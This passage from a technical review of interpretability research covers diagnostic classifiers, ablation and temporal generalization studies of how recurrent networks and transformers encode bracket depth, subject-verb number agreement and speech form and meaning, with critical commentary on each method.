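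If an LSTM uses this construction, a linear classifier should recover the type of every open bracket from the cell state, but only the type of the innermost one from the hidden state. It should recover depth from either state, because depth equals the number of filled slots in the cell state and the position of the filled slot in the hidden state. The depth errors that Sennhauser and Berwick found therefore suggest that their LSTMs did not use this layout, at least not cleanly. The joint training of Bhattamishra and colleagues may even have worked against it, since their ten classifiers read the hidden state, which would normally contain only the top of the stack.

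Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs with exactly the number of units in their formula, for 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million symbols of training, the error on closing brackets was below 0.0001, even on strings longer than those in training. With many types, the LSTMs had seen only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so they could not have memorised a response to each. These results show that LSTMs of this size can learn the task, but they do not establish that the LSTMs learn the slots.

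### Depth in transformers

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) studied the same question in transformers, which carry no state from one symbol to the next. They trained single-layer transformers on Dyck-1 and on shuffles of two, four and six bracket types, and fitted a separate classifier for the depth of each type. Even linear classifiers were accurate, while accuracy on a control task with random labels stayed near chance. The method also recovered depth from a transformer they had compiled from a known program.

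The title mentions stacks, but each of these stacks holds only one type of bracket. The only information in such a stack is its depth, so a counter would work equally well. The study did not include Dyck-2, which has two types of bracket, where a stack and a counter would differ.

Accuracy was higher for languages with more bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the depth of each type changing less often. A simpler reason could be that, with six types in a string of at most 50 symbols, most depths are 0 or 1 most of the time, so they are easier to guess.

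Random labels, like shuffled targets, are a weak control, and an untrained transformer would be a better comparison. If it spread its attention evenly over the $t$ symbols so far, it would average a value of 1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one. This average is the depth divided by $t$, so a good deal of information about depth could be present before training.

Tiwari and colleagues state that they do not claim the transformers use the decoded depth. Singh (2026) later removed the main depth direction from the final states of such transformers in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, and the share of completely correct strings fell to nearly zero.

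## How a language model stores the number of the subject

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. Sentences with attractors can distinguish two hypotheses about what a network stores. After "The keys to the cabinet", a network that stores the subject's number will give "are" a higher probability than "is", while a network that stores only the latest noun's number will give "is" the higher probability.

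### The agreement task

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural, and it was wrong only 0.83 per cent of the time. Most of these sentences are easy, however. A network that received only the common nouns was wrong 4.2 per cent of the time. When there were four attractors and no other nouns between the subject and the verb, the error rate was 17.6 per cent for the full network and up to 84 per cent for networks that received only nouns.

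Linzen and colleagues also trained a language model, an LSTM of the same size that learned only to predict the next word. They counted a sentence as correct if the model gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. It did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a far larger language model from Google still had an error rate of 28.5 per cent on sentences with a single attractor. They concluded that an LSTM does not learn agreement from predicting words.

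Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, overturned that conclusion with a more carefully tuned LSTM language model, which had two layers of 650 units. On the Wikipedia sentences, it came close to the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly on the task. A language model might still get help from meaning, since dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So Gulordava and colleagues made nonsense versions of their own test sentences by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical form. One of them begins "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The accuracies, in per cent, were:

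| | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English LSTMs | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Italian LSTMs | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| Italian speakers | 94.5 | 88.4 |

There were only 41 original sentences in English, so each one accounts for 2.4 percentage points. Some were also ambiguous. For example, "need" could be a noun after "if you have any questions or".

### Decoding number at every word

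Giulianelli and colleagues used diagnostic classifiers to find where this English model stores the subject's number. They first repeated the test and got 78.1 per cent on the original sentences and 70.7 per cent on the nonsense ones. They had no explanation for why these scores were lower than the published ones, but a likely reason is that they tested a single model, while the published figures are averages over five.

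Every word in a sentence gets the same label, the number of the main verb. Giulianelli and colleagues trained the ten classifiers described earlier, one per component, on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They then tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the language model had favoured the right verb and sentences where it had favoured the wrong one. Averaged over all time steps, accuracy on the second layer's cell state was 0.91 for the first group and 0.65 for the second, and accuracy on its hidden state was 0.90 and 0.62.

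Part of this gap results from how the sentences were grouped. The output layer uses the second layer's hidden state, and a sentence is in the second group because that state led to a higher probability for the wrong verb. The classifier should therefore do badly on that group just before the verb. How early in the sentence the two groups diverge is more informative.

The classifier may also have learned to read the number of the latest noun instead of the subject's. These numbers always matched if the training sentences had no attractors. The study's text puts no restriction on attractors in these sentences, but its shorthand for the dataset stands for sentences without any.

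### Temporal generalization matrices

To find codes that change during the sentence, Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use on brain recordings, the temporal generalization matrix. It takes four steps:

1. Select sentences with the same layout. Here the subject was at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6.
2. Sort the stored states into seven groups, one for each step.
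3. Train a separate classifier on each group.
4. Test every classifier on the states from all seven steps in new sentences.

The result is a table of 49 accuracies. On the diagonal are the classifiers tested at the step they were trained on. The other entries show whether a code that works at one step also works at another. Different hypotheses about the state predict different entries:

| What the state holds | Trained and tested at step 4 | Trained at step 1, tested at step 4 | Trained at step 0, tested at step 4 |
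| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject's number in one fixed form | high | high | high |
| Subject's number in a form that changes at every step | high | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Subject's number in one form at the subject and another afterwards | high | high | about 0.5 |
| Only the latest noun's number | high | near 0 | near 0 |

Accuracy on the diagonal can't separate these hypotheses, not even the last one from the others. Every sentence contains an attractor, which by definition has the opposite number from the subject. A classifier trained at step 4 could therefore learn to read the attractor's number and give the opposite answer. The same classifier would fail at step 1, where the latest noun is still the subject.

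For sentences that the language model got right, the matrix for the second layer's cell state fits the third hypothesis. The classifiers trained at the subject and at the verb did poorly at other steps. Those trained at steps 1 to 5 worked about equally well at all of those steps, with a slight dip at the attractor. The classifier trained at step 4 did best overall. It also worked before the attractor, so it can't have relied on reversing the attractor's number. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a more stable "deep" code for the words in between. Classifiers trained at step 4 on one component and tested on another showed that the second layer's hidden state and cell state represent the deep information in similar ways.

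For sentences that the model got wrong, the classifiers' accuracy fell below chance at steps 4 and 5. This means that they tended to predict the opposite number, as they would if the attractor's number had replaced the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues write that the states no longer contain any information about number at that point, but accuracy would then be about 0.5.

The attractor can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on these sentences was already lower at steps 0 and 1. This suggests that the model sometimes stores the subject's number poorly from the start. When Giulianelli and colleagues corrected the state at the subject, the model's agreement improved, so this poor initial storage does contribute to its errors.

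Some subjects may be hard to classify. In a sample of their network's errors, Linzen and colleagues found subjects such as "aircraft", which has the same form in the singular and the plural, and compounds such as "conservation refugees". A network may encode the number of such subjects weakly or wrongly because it couldn't determine whether they were singular or plural. Repeating the analysis on clearly marked nouns would show how much of the early weakness remains.

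*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found a different pattern in Basque. Its network reads a sentence in both directions and restores missing word endings. Diagnostic classifiers could recover much of the grammatical information needed for an ending even when the network predicted the wrong ending. But these classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves.

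### Two units that carry number over a distance

Decoding from all 650 units of a layer does not show how many of them matter. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the same English model's 1,300 units in turn, setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring the damage. They used simple sentences, with 600 examples of every combination of singular and plural nouns.

Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 damaged agreement only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 only with singular ones. These are the accuracies in per cent, with a dash for a loss of less than 10 per cent:

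| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
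| Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

No other unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the sentences with attractors when removed. Constructed sentences were necessary because removing the singular unit had little effect on accuracy on the mixed Wikipedia sentences (last row).

Gates let a single unit keep the subject's number while the network reads other nouns. At a plural subject, the input gate of unit 776 opens and the forget gate clears the old content, so the cell takes on a strongly negative value. Over the following words, the input gate stays close to 0 and the forget gate close to 1, so the attractor barely changes the cell's value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's weights to plural verbs are negative, so its negative value raises the probability of those verbs. Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects.

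The input gate stays partly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

### The short-range code

The model still handled short sentences after either unit was disabled, so it must also store number elsewhere. To look for this information, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the cell activity of all the other units at the subject. They then tested it at every later step, which gives one row of a temporal generalization matrix, and scored it by the area under the curve (AUC).

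The classifier worked well for the first few words, but its AUC fell to zero around the attractor, meaning that it ranked every plural subject below every singular one. The remaining units therefore encode the latest noun, as in the fourth hypothesis above. Classifiers that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 remained accurate throughout.

Ten second-layer units individually showed this short-range pattern. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random groups of the same size, so the model uses the short-range code. Linzen and colleagues had already seen something similar in plots of their network, where one unit consistently held the number of the main subject and another followed the most recent noun.

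These results fit the two codes that Giulianelli and colleagues found. The surface code could come mainly from the short-range units, and the deep code from units 776 and 988. This would also reconcile the distributed and local readings, because many units carry the number for a short time but very few carry it past another noun. However, the classifier that excluded units 776 and 988 was trained only at the subject, where the short-range code is strong. Training a classifier without those units at step 4 and testing it at steps 1 and 2 would show whether other units contribute to the deep code.

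The ablation results suggest that storage of the subject's number may be partly shared among units. Removing unit 988 reduced accuracy on "the boy near the cars greets" to 54.2 per cent. If only the short-range code were left, accuracy should have fallen much further, because that code gives the number of "cars". Other units may retain some information about the subject, or the inactivity of the plural unit may itself favour a singular verb.

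The studies differ somewhat on the cause of errors. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the model gave the wrong verb the higher probability, and suspected interference from the short-range units. Giulianelli and colleagues found that when the model made errors, it had encoded the number weakly from the start. The difference may come from the sentences, since Lakretz and colleagues used nouns such as "boy" and "car", which leave little doubt about their number.

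### A unit that follows the dependency

Some signal must control when the number units' gates hold a value and when they replace it. A simple rule such as "keep the number of the first noun" would work for every sentence in the table of ablations. But a network that processes syntax would need to represent whether the subject's verb is still to come.

Lakretz and colleagues looked for such a signal with the regression for syntactic depth described earlier, in which a few units had unusually large weights. Removing these units together impaired agreement in most of the sentence types with an intervening noun, compared with 1,000 random removals. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, rose between the subject and the main verb and dropped sharply after the verb, even when the words in between included two other nouns and two other verbs.

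The connections from unit 1150 are consistent with it controlling the two number units. Its weights to their forget gates were exceptionally positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean), and its weights to their input gates were exceptionally negative (16.2 and 7.2 below). When unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. For example, if it contributed +5 to a forget gate and −5 to an input gate, and nothing else contributed, the gates would be at 0.993 and 0.007, and the cell would keep about 97 per cent of its value over five words.

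This goes well beyond decoding because it connects a variable to the parts of the network that use it. Unit 1150 is probably not the only unit that controls the gates, though. If it were, removing it should have done about as much damage as removing a number unit, but only the removal of unit 776 or 988 did that much damage.

### Two dependencies at once

The mechanism should fail when the model has to remember the numbers of two subjects at once, past other nouns. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the model has to retain the number of "boy" until "knows" and, in the meantime, the number of "farmer" until "watches". If the long-range units already hold the number of "boy", they can't also hold the number of "farmer", and the short-range units will have switched to the number of "fathers".

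Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian. They first checked whether the mechanism was specific to one English network, using the published Italian model and 19 others that differed only in their initial weights. On sentences with plural subjects and singular attractors, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance. Removing more reduced it to about 10 per cent, so the damaged models defaulted strongly to the singular. In 19 of the 20 models, the top unit's gates worked as in English, and seven of those 19 used one unit for both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Gender agreement also depended on very few units.

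The study then compared four kinds of sentence, in which the two dependencies were either nested or one after the other, and the second subject was either next to its verb (short) or separated from it by another noun (long). The model should have had serious trouble only with the inner verb of long nested sentences, and its accuracy on that verb was indeed below chance when the two subjects differed in number. Accuracy on the outer verb remained above chance, although its subject was further away. On short nested sentences, the model made many errors on the inner verb but still did better than chance, as one would expect if the short-range units helped.

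This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing scores, because the proposed mechanism predicted in advance which verb would fail. In terms of the bracket languages, the network behaves as if it had a stack that holds only one item, plus a short-lived memory of the most recent noun.

The unit's activity also counts against the first-noun rule, because the unit doesn't keep the number of the sentence's first noun indefinitely. In sentences such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the published model's main number unit returned to its baseline after "says" and then stored the number of "friend". In nested sentences it held the outer subject's number past the inner verb, so not every verb makes it release the number.

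In a parallel experiment, 61 Italian speakers had to spot agreement errors in the same kinds of sentences. Their mistakes followed a similar pattern, but they remained above chance on the inner verb. Unlike the model, they had the advantage of 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions and feedback after every sentence.

The same issue affects a later comparison with transformers. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes, 2021) found that four transformers handled short inner dependencies almost perfectly, but that adding three words to the inner dependency reduced their accuracy to below chance. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) points out that such studies didn't prompt the models, and reports that two models improved significantly with eight examples in the prompt. Poor accuracy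 without examples therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the capacity for nested agreement.

### Agreement in newer models

Transformers don't have to carry the subject's number through every intervening word, because attention can retrieve it from the subject's position. The mechanism can still be very sparse. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced most of the agreement behaviour of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. The model had learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of its training, but at that stage it used many more neurons and two different attention heads. The mechanism can therefore change while accuracy stays stable, which is a good reason to repeat a diagnostic analysis at several points in training.

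A small transformer also defaulted to singular verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, removed features for "plural" from its states. Intervening on the singular features had less effect. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of that mark, and they found similar results in two larger models. The English LSTM, by contrast, had a separate unit for singular subjects and was at chance without it.

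In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared subject-verb agreement with other kinds, such as "these books" and "the girls saw themselves", in seven transformers. For each grammatical phenomenon, they selected the 1 per cent of units that differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. The sets for different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units, while the sets for agreement and other phenomena shared 6 to 8 per cent. Removing a phenomenon's own units lowered accuracy by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. Removing one unit from the LSTM had a far larger effect, but the 7.6 per cent average covers 67 phenomena, many of which don't require remembering a noun past an attractor.

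State-space models such as Mamba are closer to the LSTM because they also carry a recurrent state from word to word. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tried to recover known intermediate concepts from three versions of Mamba. Recovery improved on at least five of six families of tasks when they used the recurrent state along with the vectors that pass between layers. The nested sentences could also test whether this kind of recurrent state can hold the numbers of two subjects at once.

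## What recurrent models of spoken image descriptions encode

The agreement networks received words as symbols, but a recording of speech contains no such symbols and no reliable gaps between words, and a person never says a word exactly the same way twice. Several groups have trained recurrent networks on spoken descriptions of pictures, without transcriptions, and used diagnostic classifiers to test whether phonemes, words and meanings can be decoded from the hidden states.

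### Matching captions with pictures

A visually grounded speech model has one encoder for spoken captions and another for images. Both produce a vector of the same length, and training moves the vectors of a matching caption and image close together. Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, built a recurrent version whose speech encoder works in four steps:

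1. Every 10 milliseconds, 13 numbers summarise the spectrum and loudness of the sound.
2. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring measurements and passes on one vector for every 30 milliseconds.
3. Five recurrent layers of 512 units process these vectors. They are recurrent highway layers, close relatives of the GRU that here update their state twice per time step. The output of each layer is added to its input.
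4. A weighted average of the top layer's states, with learned weights, gives a single vector for the caption, which the encoder scales to length 1.

The image encoder is much simpler. It takes the features that VGG-16, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, computes for the image, and applies one linear layer. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{(c,p)} \Bigl( \sum_{c'} \bigl[d(c,p) - d(c',p) + \alpha\bigr]_+ + \sum_{p'} \bigl[d(c,p) - d(c,p') + \alpha\bigr]_+ \Bigr)$$

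where $(c,p)$ is a caption with its own picture, $c'$ runs over the captions of other pictures, and $p'$ runs over the other pictures. The expression $[x]_+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The distance $d$ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the margin $\alpha$ is a constant, often 0.2. If a matching pair is at a distance of 0.3, a wrong caption at 0.4 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.6 adds nothing because it is already far enough away. The wrong pairs are essential. Without them, the encoders could reach a perfect score by giving every caption and every image the same vector.

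Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi trained one network on MS COCO, a large collection of photographs, using synthetic speech for the captions. They trained another on Flickr8k, which has 8,000 images and captions read aloud by people. When they searched for an image using its spoken caption, the correct image had a median rank of 13 out of 5,000 with synthetic speech and 48 out of 1,000 with human speech.

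### Form in the lower layers, meaning in the upper ones

"Couch" and "sofa" sound different but go with the same pictures, while "sail" and "sale" sound the same but go with different ones. The first layer receives only sound, and the final vector has to lie near the vector of the matching image, which contains no information about sound. This suggests that lower layers encode the form of speech and higher layers its meaning. The loss doesn't require this, because it only compares the final vectors. The shift from form to meaning could happen all at once in the last step, or the upper layers could add meaning without losing form.

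The speech encoder gets no text or phoneme labels, so any information about phonemes or words in its states is a by-product of learning to match spoken captions with pictures. The image features do depend partly on human labels, because VGG-16 learned from photographs that people had labelled by object.

### Phoneme strings as input

Gelderloos and Chrupała tested the hypothesis in 2016 with a simpler input. They converted the MS COCO captions to phonemes and removed the word boundaries, so the network received each caption as an unbroken string of symbols. The network had three GRU layers of 1,024 units, and a linear layer predicted the image's features from the top layer's final state. It ranked the correct image in the top five of 5,000 for 18.0 per cent of the captions, compared with 20.5 per cent for a similar network that received whole words.

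They then measured form and meaning in each layer:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in predicting word boundaries | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with phoneme edit distance | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| The same, frequent words only | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The first row comes from logistic classifiers that predicted, at every phoneme, whether a word ended there. For the other rows, Gelderloos and Chrupała fed the network 3,000 pairs of single words and computed the similarity between the final states for the two words in each pair. They correlated these similarities with human ratings and with edit distance. The edit distance is the number of phonemes one has to change, add or remove to turn one word into the other, divided by the length of the longer word.

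The word boundary scores are weak evidence that the network learned about words. Always answering "no boundary" is correct 71 per cent of the time, and a classifier given only the last two phonemes, with no input from the network, scored 0.87. With the last four phonemes it scored 0.95, so even the network's lowest layer had lost much of the input's information about boundaries.

The ratings are better evidence, since how similarly two words are spelled in phonemes is only weakly related to how similar their meanings are (across the 3,000 pairs, human ratings and edit distance correlate at only −0.08). The correlation of −0.15 in the third layer also means that this layer still encodes some information about form.

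For each sentence, Gelderloos and Chrupała also found the sentence with the most similar final state in each layer. The phonemes that a sentence shared with its match were on average 12.1 positions from the end in the first layer and 16.8 in the third, so the higher layers retained information for longer.

### From phonemes to sound

Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017) repeated the test on sound. For most analyses, they averaged each layer's states over the whole utterance and compared these averages with the caption vector and with an average of the raw sound features.

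A linear regression predicted an utterance's length best from layer 2 on synthetic speech and from layers 3 and 4 on human speech. On synthetic speech, even the averaged sound features explained much of the variation in length, possibly because silence at the beginning and end makes up a larger share of a short recording.

The test for individual words used a classifier with one hidden layer. It received two vectors, one for the utterance and one for the sound of a target word, and had to decide whether the word occurred in the utterance. Every word paired with an utterance that contained it was also paired with one that didn't, so word frequency alone did not help the classifier. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 in layer 4 for synthetic speech and at 0.65 in layer 3 for human speech, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In both networks, accuracy was lower with the caption vector than with the best hidden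 layer.

The study tested how well the network encodes meaning using sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness. The correlation between these ratings and the similarity of the network's vectors rose up to layer 4 and dipped in layer 5. Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi suspected that layer 5 was too closely tuned to MS COCO. On MS COCO sentences, agreement with a network trained on written captions kept rising through all the layers, which supports their explanation. But related sentences also tend to share words, so part of the correlation may come from word identity rather than meaning.

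The last test used 34 pairs of homonyms, such as "sale" and "sail". A logistic classifier received the vector for a whole utterance and predicted which of the two words it contained. Performance improved with depth, but some pairs remained impossible to distinguish. One was "peaking" and "peeking", because nearly every "peaking" in the captions was a misspelling of "peeking".

Since the two words sound the same, the classifier must have relied on the rest of the sentence. If a caption also mentions a boat, a classifier that detects the boat will correctly predict "sail", even if the network hasn't distinguished the two words. The test therefore shows that a sentence's topic becomes easier to decode in higher layers, which is a weaker claim than that the network resolves ambiguous words.

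### Phonemes and synonyms

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, examined form more closely in the network trained on synthetic speech. They used speech recognition software to find where each phoneme began and ended in 5,000 utterances. They then averaged each layer's states over each phoneme's duration and trained a logistic classifier with an L2 penalty on two thirds of the data to identify the phoneme.

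Always choosing the most common phoneme would be wrong 89 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on the raw sound features made far fewer errors, and those trained on the recurrent layers made fewer still. Errors were lowest for recurrent layers 1 and 2 and rose in later layers, although layer 5 still encoded a good deal about phonemes.

A second test needed no classifier. The researchers took three syllables such as "be", "me" and "my", where the second differs from each of the others by one phoneme, and the first and third differ by two. A representation passes if "my" is closer to "me" than to "be". These are the shares of 34,288 such triples that passed, with 0.5 expected by chance:

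| Sound features | Convolution | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Caption vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The second test has no weights to fit and agrees with the first, so the peak at layers 1 and 2 cannot be produced by the classifier alone. Alishahi and colleagues were most surprised that so much phonological information remained in layer 5. A simple explanation is that each recurrent layer adds its output to its input, so information from lower layers continues upwards unless a higher layer cancels it.

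The synonym test reverses the logic of the homonym test. For 25 pairs of synonyms, Alishahi and colleagues collected the captions that contained either word and synthesised each one twice, once with each synonym. The rest of the sentence was the same, so a classifier could tell the two versions apart only by the form of the word. The classifier made few errors on any recurrent layer but considerably more on the caption vector.

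The caption vector and the layer 5 average combine the same states and, apart from scaling, differ only in how much weight they give each moment of the caption. The loss of information about form at the last step must therefore come from this weighting, which favours some moments and nearly drops others.

The size of that loss is less certain. If cross-validation put the two versions of a sentence in different folds, the error would rise, as it does for any near-identical pairs with opposite labels. It would rise most for the caption vector, where the two versions are most alike.

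### Synthetic speech and averages over time

The synthetic captions use a single voice at a constant tempo, with no background noise. A common word such as "man" sounds almost the same every time, so a phoneme classifier can succeed on new utterances partly by recognising familiar words. Testing the classifier on words absent from its training data would show how much its accuracy depends on this. The results also can't show whether the network would identify a phoneme across different speakers, which is a large part of the difficulty of recognising real speech.

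Averaging over each phoneme may also understate how much form the higher layers encode. At one state per 30 milliseconds, a phoneme that lasts 90 milliseconds covers three states. If a higher layer encodes the phoneme only after it has ended, an average over those three states will miss it. Shifting the window by a few steps would show whether this explains some of the decline above layer 2. Averaging may put the raw features at a disadvantage too, because it removes changes within a phoneme that a recurrent state can retain.

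Later results on human speech differ on where the peak falls. In their 2020 comparison with random networks, Chrupała and colleagues found that phonemes were mostly easiest to decode from layers 3 and 4 of a four-layer GRU trained on Flickr8k. The length scores from 2017 had also peaked at a later layer for human speech, which the researchers attributed to the smaller dataset. In *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, Räsänen (2026) describes a 2021 study by Khorrami and Räsänen that compared recurrent and convolutional encoders on synthetic and human speech. Phonemes were most prominent in the early layers, syllables in the middle and words in the deeper layers, whichever kind of speech the networks had learned from. The order from form to words therefore seems fairly robust, although the particular layers seem to vary between studies.

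### Testing for a level or for an algorithm

The hypothesis about form and meaning predicts only how scores change from one layer to the next, whereas the cumulative strategy for arithmetic specifies a value for the hidden state after every symbol. Many different procedures could produce the same trend across layers. For example, phoneme scores could fall with depth both in a network that assembles words from phonemes and in one that responds to a few distinctive syllables.

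These studies also differ from the arithmetic experiment in that they compare the same target on different states, rather than two targets on the same states. Anything that makes one layer easier to read than another, such as a delay in the upper layers, can therefore change which layer scores highest. Form and meaning are also measured on different scales, so we can't tell which of them a layer encodes more strongly by comparing an accuracy of 0.82 for word boundaries with a correlation of 0.28 with human ratings.

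Researchers can get closer to a network's algorithm by studying how it settles on a word while the sound is still arriving. Psychologists have models of how people do this. In the COHORT model, the first sounds activate every word that begins with them, and words drop out once they no longer match. In TRACE, the active words also suppress each other. Both models predict which words are active at each moment, so researchers can compare these predictions with what a network does.

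### How the networks recognise single words

Havard, Chevrot and Besacier (2019), in *Word Recognition, Competition, and Activation in a Model of Visually Grounded Speech*, trained a network with five GRU layers on the synthetic MS COCO captions. They then gave it 80 single object names, although it had received only full captions before. For 40 of these words, at least eight of the ten closest images showed the named object. This result goes beyond decoding because it shows that a word's sound affects the network's output in the right way.

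To follow recognition over time, Havard and colleagues used gating, a technique from psychology in which listeners hear more and more of a word. With "giraffe", the first two phonemes were enough for all ten images to show giraffes. When the recording lacked only the first phoneme, none did. They suggest that the network can recognize words early because its vocabulary is small and the words in it rarely overlap. People also rely on the beginnings of words, but they can often recover a missing beginning.

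Havard and colleagues tested competition between words with 29 pairs that begin alike. As "meter" played, the captions of the 50 closest images first contained "meat", then "meter" once the final vowel began. With "player", images of plates appeared first and remained common after the word was complete. They conclude that the network activates competing words one after the other, whereas COHORT and TRACE predict that the words become active together.

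Counting the 50 closest images is a coarse way to detect competing words. If the vector for a partial word lies between two groups of images but slightly closer to one, that group could fill all 50 places, and the other word would seem inactive. Diagnostic classifiers for the individual words, applied to the hidden states at every time step, would score each word separately and could detect two that are active at once.

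Work on human speech found an effect of competition too. Scholten, Merkx and Scharenborg (2020), in *Learning to Recognise Words using Visually Grounded Speech*, reported that a recurrent network trained on Flickr8k recognised words less well when more words shared their beginning. Merkx, Scholten and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech*, confirmed this with 20 LSTM networks, which differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. They used 50 frequent nouns and 50 frequent verbs, recorded by two new speakers, and labelled by hand what each test image showed. The table gives the average share of the ten closest images that showed the right object or action. The last column is the best possible score for always returning the same ten images:

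| Word form | Trained | Untrained | Same ten images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular noun | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Plural noun | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Verb, basic form | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Verb, third person | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Verb, "-ing" form | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The networks clearly recognised nouns but did not recognise most verbs at all. Merkx and colleagues point out that the image features came from a network trained to recognise objects rather than actions. Some of the verbs that the networks recognised well, such as "surfing", nearly always occur with a particular object, so the networks may have responded to the object instead.

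The networks also distinguished singular from plural, though only slightly. Among the correct images, 49 per cent showed several objects when the word was plural and 43 per cent when it was singular. This difference appeared only after the networks had processed the plural ending. This suggests that the LSTM encodes some information about parts of words, even though it learned from whole captions.

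### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use transformers, and one challenges the idea that training with images helps a speech network encode meaning. Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, compared wav2vec2, which learns from speech alone, with FaST-VGS+, which starts from wav2vec2 and continues training with speech and images. Training with images made the representations of different recordings of the same word much more similar, but the representations of synonyms became slightly less similar in the later layers.

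They also measured how tightly words of related meaning cluster, using 117 words in nine groups such as vegetables and emotions. After training with images, the best-layer score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.50 to 0.21 for concrete words and from 0.54 to 0.14 for abstract words. The same kind of training improved both scores for the text model BERT.

The clustering scores need a control, such as scores for randomly shuffled groups. Before measuring them, Sauter and colleagues used the group labels to find the directions that best separate the groups, and with 117 words in 768 dimensions, a linear method can separate almost any grouping. The synonym result doesn't depend on this step, however, and it supports the same conclusion.

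The finding is a good reason to test separately for word identity and word meaning, which the sentence-level tests of 2017 did not do. But it does not overturn the results for recurrent networks. Those networks learned from pictures from the start, and in the 2016 network, the similarities between single words matched human ratings better in each higher layer. FaST-VGS+ also continued to train on wav2vec2's original task, which rewards acoustic detail.

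Other recent work supports the view that the training task determines where each kind of information is encoded. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), phoneme probes were most accurate in layers 5 to 8 for all four families of speech models, rather than in the lowest layers. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) found the familiar sequence of acoustic, phonetic and syllabic peaks in the earlier layers of wav2vec2 and of a first version of HuBERT, another model that learns from speech alone. In a second version of HuBERT, trained to predict labels derived from a higher layer of the first, more abstract structure peaked in earlier layers than phonemes, syllables and word forms did, so depth alone does not determine the order from form to meaning.

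## Changing the hidden state with the classifier

A diagnostic classifier can predict a variable perfectly from units that the network never uses. Suppose two units both hold the subject's number, 1 for plural and −1 for singular, but every later computation gives the second unit a weight of 0. A classifier fitted to the second unit alone would make no errors, yet deleting that unit would not change the network's output. Decoding accuracy depends only on the states and the labels, not on the weights that turn those states into an output. To find out whether the network uses the variable, a researcher has to change the state and check whether the output changes.

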